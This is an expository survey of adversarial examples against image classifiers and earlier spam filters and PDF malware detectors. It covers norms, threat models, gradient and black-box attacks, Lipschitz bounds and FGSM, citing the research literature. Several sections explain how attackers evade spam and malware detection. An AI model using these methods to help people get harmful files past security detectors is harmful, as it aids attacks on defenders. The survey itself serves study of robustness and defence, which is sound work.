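# Adversarial examples: how small input changes mislead neural networks, from digital images to physical objects and control systems

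## Classifiers, gradients and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images and neural networks, the models used in modern image recognition. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) gave students at MIT an example in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. A faint pattern laid over a photograph of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner, although a person still sees the same pig.

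Some researchers study adversarial examples for security reasons, since people with something to gain will try to get past spam filters and malware detectors. Others study them without an attacker in mind, to learn how a system can fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a deliberate search for the worst input can expose rare failures that random testing would almost never find.

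### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual convention that each number is a brightness between 0 and 1. A grey image $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide has $hw$ numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. In a programming tutorial, Anish Athalye uses a classifier that takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Such an image can be treated as a point $x$ in a space of 268,203 dimensions, and a small change to it as a move to a nearby point. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change they can hold is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale.

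A classifier is a function from such points to labels. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers $z$ from the layer before it, forms many weighted sums, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple function $\varphi$ to every result:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \varphi(Wz + b)$$

The weights $W$ and the constants $b$ are the network's parameters. The most common choice for $\varphi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that it behaves like a weighted sum within a small enough region around most inputs, but the weights differ from region to region.

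The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "pig", "dog" and "airliner" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People treat these numbers as probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they reliably measure how likely the label is to be right.

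### Two uses of the gradient

Training requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong an output is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the picture is a pig and about 2.41 if it is an airliner.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. In training, the inputs stay fixed and there is one slope for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The training program moves every parameter a short way downhill, then repeats this with other images. Mądry and colleagues' notes set the attack beside this procedure as its mirror image. The attacker holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that pushes the loss up:

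$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The input gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each of the 268,203 pixel values. Ordinary machine-learning software can produce it using the same calculation that training uses. An attacker who has the input gradient knows whether to brighten or darken each colour of each pixel.

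However, the gradient describes the loss only near the current image and may be inaccurate further away. Athalye's tutorial program therefore takes many steps, recomputing the gradient each time. It also limits how far each pixel value can move from the original, so that the final image still resembles the first.

### How large is a change?

"Too far" needs a definition, and the field has mostly taken its definitions from the family of $L_p$ norms, which reduce the whole list of changes $\delta$ to one number:

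$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As $p$ grows without limit, the result approaches the size of the largest single change, and this limit is called the $L_\infty$ norm. The $L_0$ "norm" counts the entries that differ. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead of separate colour values, and the table below uses the same count.

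| Change to a 299 × 299 colour image | $L_0$ (pixels) | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 89,401 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 89,401 | 16.2 | 0.031 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 88 pixels from black to white | 88 | 16.2 | 1.0 |

In the second row, each value moves by 8/255, or about 0.031, which is the $L_\infty$ size. The $L_2$ size is 0.031 times the square root of 268,203 (about 518), or a little over 16. The fourth row has the same $L_2$ size, but its change is a scatter of white dots, while the second row's is a slight shift across the entire picture, so a size means little unless the reader knows the norm.

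These norms only approximate how similar two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three, wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity." *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that slightly shifting or rotating a photograph changes almost every pixel, so the norm is large even though hardly anyone will see a difference. A change with a small norm, however, can erase an edge that a person relies on. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a handwritten 3 and 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. Some images of different digits are closer together, by both $L_0$ and $L_2$, than an image and a noisy copy of itself.

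Experiments with human viewers support the complaint. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected people's ratings of altered images and concluded that $L_p$ norms do not track those ratings. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of 32 widely cited papers used pixel norms and, after its own tests on people, advised against using them to define a small change. It also advised against the obvious replacements, including distances computed from a neural network's internal features. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reported that changes too faint for people to notice can alter which of two pictures is closer to a third, as measured by these learned distances.

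Researchers still use norms despite these problems because norms are exact and easy to compute with. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, and that a model which withstands every small-norm change may still fail against a realistic attacker. But they argue that a model that fails under these narrow limits will almost certainly fail under looser ones. That seems a fair reason to use norms as a minimum test, but a weak reason to treat them as a description of what attackers do.

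### The attacker's budget, goal and knowledge

A change to the input is called a perturbation, and the largest one allowed, measured in a stated norm, is the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. A budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.031. The allowed images then form a small box around the original, with 268,203 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone testing a defence keep to the budget its designers stated. If the designers claimed resistance to perturbations up to an $L_2$ size of 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger perturbation may be instructive, but it does not refute their claim.

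An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "airliner". This is harder, and how much harder depends on the label chosen, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. "Targeted" has a second meaning in the older security literature. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call an attack targeted when it is aimed at particular inputs or users, regardless of which wrong label results.

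The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks them and typically submits inputs, called queries, and reads the scores or just the labels that the model returns. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model and attack that, hoping that the result transfers, meaning that it fools the original model as well. NIST calls the cases in between "grey-box", for instance when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

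Carlini and colleagues defend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, though this may seem unrealistic. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, but the converse does not hold. The terminology has been stable for years, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still uses the same three norms and the same division between white-box and black-box attacks.

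### Robustness at a point, and why accuracy misses it

With a norm and a budget in hand, one can write down exactly what it would mean for a classifier $f$ to resist attack at an input $x$. The label must be the same for every allowed $x'$:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

This condition must hold for every input in the neighbourhood, so one counterexample disproves it, and no number of successful trials can prove it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier can meet the condition while being wrong at $x$, and it is then wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A useful score for a whole model therefore counts the test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it also meets the condition.

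Researchers usually cannot compute the exact share of inputs that a large network classifies correctly under every change within the budget, so they estimate upper and lower bounds. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound, since a better attack might find more errors. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only the inputs with a guarantee of correct classification under every change within the budget. If an attack leaves 60% of images correctly classified and a proof covers 45%, the true share is between 45% and 60%.

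Ordinary test accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. It is calculated only at the test points $x$, not at nearby inputs, so it does not measure resistance to noise or attack. Mądry and colleagues trace the problem to training, which lowers the average loss over typical images without accounting for an adversary. Such training should be expected to produce only good average performance. Biggio and Roli illustrate the point with two hypothetical classifiers. The one with higher accuracy on clean images loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would favour the less robust model.

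Adding random noise to the test images checks nearby inputs, but it is a poor way to find adversarial ones. If the boundary between two labels is roughly flat near a given image, the attacker can change the image in the direction that leads straight to the boundary. A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the noise's size moves the image closer to it. Random noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the attacker's change to reach the boundary. For a 299 × 299 colour image, that factor is about 518.

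Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this scaling holds with high probability for linear classifiers and for others whose boundaries curve only slightly. In their example, random noise had to be roughly 400 times as large as the worst-case change to make a network mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, and the noise was plainly visible. They also studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker makes the best use of $m$ randomly chosen directions. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$, so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. In tests on four networks, with 1,000 images for each, the measured sizes were on average within about 10% of this formula for values of $m$ down to 1% of $d$. The evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat is weaker, because it comes from plotted cross-sections rather than measurements of curvature.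 Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, later obtained the same $\sqrt{d}$ scaling for those kinds of noise.

Even many tests with random noise can miss a failure that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker with the input gradient can use it to search for the failure directly.

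### The Lipschitz constant

There is a way to say something about all neighbours at once, without searching through them. Suppose that the network's scores can never change faster than a certain rate. Writing $F(x)$ for the list of scores, a number $L$ bounds that rate if

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F$. It limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. The definition applies to the scores and not to the label, because the label jumps at a decision boundary.

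The label cannot change until the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, has closed. Brau and colleagues combine the margin with this limit to guarantee that no input change with an $L_2$ norm smaller than the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ can alter the label. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the highest score can fall while the second-highest rises. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.6, no change with an $L_2$ norm below about 0.42 can alter the label.

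$L$ is hard to compute. Each layer has its own constant, which for a weighted sum is the greatest factor by which its weights can stretch any input, and for a ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit for the whole network, but it is usually far too high because it assumes that a single change is stretched as much as possible at every layer. Ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024, even if no actual image comes near it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network, so in practice people use upper limits, some closer to the true value than others. A low limit together with a wide margin proves that an image is safe, but a high limit is inconclusive because the network may be fragile or the estimate may be poor.

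## From spam filters to image classifiers: the discovery, 2004–2013

### Spam as a game

Spammers altered their messages to fool classifiers long before anyone did the same to image-recognition networks. Early filters learned which words were typical of spam, so spammers added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a mathematical game between a filter and an adversary.

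Dalvi and colleagues studied a filter that used naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. Every change the adversary makes to a message has a cost, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The adversary therefore looks for the lowest-cost altered version that the filter will accept, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". If the adversary can only add words, and each word costs the same, the best strategy is to start with the words that lower the total most and stop once it falls below the threshold.

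Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead. They then built a filter that also accounts for the spam messages the adversary could have altered to produce the one received. This filter missed only 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, but it had the advantage of being given the adversary's exact costs and method. When the two sides played many rounds with added words, their strategies never settled. The innocent words the adversary added came to count as signs of spam, so the adversary stopped using them, and they began to count as innocent again.

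Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely know the filter. In their version, now called a black-box attack, the attacker can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The attacker starts with a message that gets through and removes its differences from the intended spam one at a time, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that, against a filter that adds up word scores, this procedure never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the attack changed a median of 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never got started, which were 16% of runs against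 one type of filter and 28% against the other.

### Following the gradient past a malware detector

These attacks worked against linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Some researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and that their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's calculations were too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli thought the attack was poorly suited to a nonlinear target, because the gradient shows which features to change even when the classifier is nonlinear.

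Šrndić and Laskov joined them to test the idea. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM looks for the boundary that separates two classes of training examples with the widest possible gap, and a function called a kernel can let that boundary curve. Both kinds of classifier compute a score $g(x)$ that is high for malicious inputs and low for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker solves

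$$\min_x \ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $d_{\max}$ is the attacker's budget. The program takes a small step down the gradient of $g$, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step goes over budget, the program moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region. It also keeps lowering the score after the label has changed, because a defender could catch a borderline example by adjusting the threshold slightly.

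Plain descent can get stuck, since $g$ may be flat or unreliable in regions far from any training data. Biggio and colleagues therefore added what they called a mimicry term, which rewards resemblance to $n$ known legitimate examples $x_i$:

$$\min_x \ g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $k$ is largest when $x$ is close to $x_i$, $h$ sets what counts as close, and $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance matters.

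Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 by up to the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white, without trying to hide the change. Without the mimicry term, the SVM soon labelled the image a 7, though it looked little like one. With the term, the SVM's score fell more slowly and the image became a visible blend of the two digits.

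Their more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. Deleting parts of a PDF can break it but adding parts is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. With the detectors set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, the linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 added keywords. SVMs with curved boundaries took more added keywords to evade. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust, only because their scores were so flat that the gradient descent stalled. Adding the mimicry term allowed the descent to continue, and far more files evaded detection.

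Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no access to the detector's parameters or training data. This attacker collected 100 other files, recorded the detector's labels for them, trained a substitute detector on those labels and attacked the substitute. Without the mimicry term, the resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it.

### Who came first

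Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial examples to the spam work of 2004 and note that others had fooled fingerprint readers with plastic fingers even earlier. Many later papers date the field to 2014, when computer-vision researchers took it up, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. The two sides largely agree about the gradient attack. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Ian Goodfellow, who worked on the better-known image experiments, describes the two groups' discoveries as concurrent and says that Biggio's group published first, earlier in 2013. His oldest written record of the image work is an e-mail from 2012. He also takes credit for the term "adversarial examples".

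Biggio and Roli describe their group's altered digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 paper says the digit classifier was linear. The paper's nonlinear targets were the PDF detectors.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the work on images with a different aim, to understand what networks had learned (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). By Biggio and Roli's account, the team searched for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the background or the object itself to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. This finding attracted far more attention than the malware result had. In 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

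### The closest image with the wrong label

A good network can recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even though the pixels are completely different from those in any training image. Researchers had taken something that seems much easier for granted, namely that a network would label an image correctly if it was almost identical to one it had learned from. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this assumption was false. (Their other finding was that individual units in a network's upper layers are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.)

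For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

$$\min_r \ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value between black and white. The problem is hard to solve exactly, partly because a label jumps from one value to another and so gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement on the label with the loss for label $l$, which changes smoothly:

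$$\min_r \ c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the image towards the wrong label, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. If $c$ is too large, the image hardly moves and keeps its label, while a $c$ that is too small changes the label but moves the image further than necessary. The program solves the problem for many values of $c$ to find where the attack starts to fail. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they sought the minimum $c$ that works, but in the formula as printed, the largest such $c$ gives the closest image. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, avoided the confusion by attaching the constant to the loss instead. They start with a tiny constant and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between failing and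 successful values.

For each value of $c$, Szegedy and colleagues used a standard method called box-constrained L-BFGS. Like gradient descent, it follows slopes, but it also uses its recent steps to estimate how the slopes are changing, so it can choose better steps. The "box" constraint keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. Because the loss of a neural network has many valleys, the method may miss the closest adversarial example. The sizes Szegedy and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

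### Every image they tried

The main target was AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising photographs. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They measured the size of a change, which they called its distortion, as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

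Over 64 images the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. The paper's illustration shows altered photographs chosen at random, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The attack also stopped a network with about a billion parameters, trained on frames from YouTube, from recognising cars in altered images.

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues attacked six simpler classifiers. Two were networks with two hidden layers and test errors of about 1.6%. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly 16 times as large, made the digits almost unreadable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The $\sqrt{d}$ rule for flat boundaries gives a factor of 28 for 784 pixels, which is of the same order.

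A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the deeper networks. This was an early sign that depth did not cause the failures, at least on MNIST. A very strong penalty on large weights raised the average distortion needed to fool a linear classifier to 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

### Adversarial examples that fool other networks

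Adversarial examples tuned to one network can also mislead others. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by running each MNIST classifier on the adversarial examples made for the others. Examples made for the larger of the two networks with hidden layers caused 20.3% errors on the smaller one, while those made for the smaller caused 6.6% on the larger. Examples made for the strongly penalised linear classifier caused between 34% and 76% errors on the other classifiers, but they were also more than twice as distorted as the other examples.

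These classifiers had all learned from the same images, so they might have picked up the same accidental patterns. To rule this out, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half. Network C had the same design as A but was trained on the second half. All three mislabelled about 2% of unaltered test images. The table gives their errors on altered images.

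| Test images altered by | Distortion | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest attack on A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest attack on B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest attack on C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Amplified attack on A | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Amplified attack on B | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
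| Amplified attack on C | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, examples transferred weakly between networks trained on the two halves. Examples made for A caused 5.9% errors on C, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. This is expected because the search stops just across A's boundary, so C still labels the image correctly if its own boundary is slightly further away. When Szegedy and colleagues pushed the images further in the same direction, to a distortion of 0.1, C's errors rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. The two networks therefore had weaknesses in similar directions despite having no training images in common. Sharing training images still mattered a great deal, since amplified examples transferred between A and B, which were trained on the same half, with at least 96% success.

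The evidence for transfer was narrow. It came from small networks without the convolutional layers used in image recognition, all tested on handwritten digits, and Szegedy and colleagues reported no transfer figures for AlexNet. Accounts also differ on who discovered transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli point to the earlier PDF experiment, which used a substitute detector. That substitute was the same type of classifier as the target and had learned from the target's labels. Szegedy and colleagues showed that transfer can occur without either advantage.

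### Multiplying the layers of AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a small change could grow as it passes through a network. For each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights, they computed a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the layer can stretch a change. For a fully connected layer, the bound is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over the image, so a Fourier transform can break the layer up into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency. Its bound is the largest singular value found in any of them. Pooling steps and ReLUs never stretch a change, so they don't increase the network's overall bound.

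The five convolutional layers had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers had bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplied together, they give

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 793{,}000$$

This number is too large to give a useful guarantee for any image. Suppose AlexNet's top score for a photograph is 10 points above the next. The label is then guaranteed to stay the same only for changes with an $L_2$ size below $10 / (\sqrt{2} \times 793{,}000)$, or about 0.000009. The smallest change an image file can store, one step in one colour of one pixel, is about 440 times as large.

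The number also does not prove that AlexNet is fragile, since it is only an upper limit. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, though strictly this holds only for changes up to a size that depends on the margin. They suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training, an idea that later work on certified networks developed.

Better estimates for AlexNet still gave bounds too large to be useful. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) obtained 36 million from a layer-by-layer calculation and 5.45 million from a more refined one, and judged the first figure to be probably well above the true constant. Both are larger than the product of the 2013 values, which cover only the layers with weights and leave out AlexNet's normalisation steps. The simple product is still widely used because it is easy to compute. *Improved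 Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

A Carnegie Mellon reading group discussed the paper in November 2014, and the speaker raised another objection in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. A Lipschitz constant measures the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no real photographs. But adversarial examples depend on how the network behaves near real images, so even an exact global constant would explain them poorly.

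### Training on the failures, and a conjecture about pockets

Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples into the training images and continually replaced some of them with new ones. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size with a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they also altered the outputs of the hidden layers, and changes to the higher layers seemed to help most.

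These errors were measured on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether the network had become harder to attack, so the experiment showed only a gain in accuracy. The method was also slow, since every new example required its own L-BFGS search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that the computation required had made the approach impractical. Adversarial training became a serious defence only when attacks needed less computation.

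Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network that does so well on new images can fail so close to nearly every one of them. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers". Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to any point on a line, yet a point chosen at random will almost certainly not be one. Similarly, test images would almost never fall into a pocket, but a deliberate search from any of them would soon find one.

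The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's scores change continuously. If a wrong label is clearly ahead at one point, it is also ahead throughout some small region around that point. Tabacof and Valle measured how large these regions are by adding random noise to adversarial images. They used 125 images for each of three classifiers, and 100 noise samples per image at every noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change before the images completely lost the wrong label. The regions around correctly labelled images were more stable still, but the adversarial images were clearly not isolated points. By then Goodfellow and colleagues had rejected the idea of finely scattered pockets, which two of them had helped to propose, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

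## A linear explanation and a one-step attack, 2014–2016

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a change $\eta$ to an image $x$ moves the score by the weighted sum of the changes:

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the score most by adding $\varepsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every value with a negative one, so that every change raises the score. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. This rise grows with the number of values, even though no single value changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

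Many ImageNet networks take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the aligned change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and if the weights are all of similar size, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.04. The aligned change is therefore about 388 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. If the score is the gap between two logits, a shift of 15 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by more than three million, while a shift of 0.04 changes it by about 4%.

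Trained networks show the same contrast. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, moved every pixel value of 200 ImageNet photographs up or down by 0.02. Choosing up or down at random did not affect the decisions of four test networks. When the choices came from attacks on 270 other networks, the four networks' average accuracy fell from 81.8% to 13.2%.

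### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves much like one near any given image. Engineers prefer components such as ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easier to train. If the network is nearly linear, a first-order expansion should predict its loss $J$ well:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

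An $L_\infty$ limit restricts each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term $g_i \eta_i$ is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. For a linear two-class model, the formula gives the worst possible change exactly. For a neural network, it only approximates that change, but it takes just one gradient calculation, which made adversarial training practical.

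The paper's best-known picture shows a panda that GoogLeNet, a large image-recognition network, labels a gibbon after one such step. The step size was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
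|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF unit responds only to inputs close to one stored point, so it is far from linear. The RBF network still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence, which fits the linear explanation. It was also a weak classifier, and deeper versions meant to resist attack had high training error.

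The MNIST results are weak evidence about invisible changes, because 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily. The CIFAR-10 step is not on the same 0-to-1 scale, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

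### Why adversarial examples transfer

If networks are nearly linear, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. A large enough step in that direction raises the loss of any model whose gradient points roughly the same way. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the step size $\varepsilon$ for one MNIST image, the maxout network's scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. They took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, finely scattered pockets.

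Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different models have similar gradients because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Learning that classifier from different samples of the data gives roughly the same weights, which would explain why adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the maxout network's adversarial examples to the softmax and RBF classifiers. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF and maxout networks did so 54.3% of the time. The softmax classifier is linear, so its higher agreement with the maxout network supports the explanation, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it did not account for every shared mistake.

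### The tilted boundary

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that as the number of pixels increases, the score itself, $w^\top x$, can grow as fast as the change in the score. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16, despite the 50-fold increase in pixels.

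They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Its images had 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. An attacker could change the label only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, where a person would change the label too.

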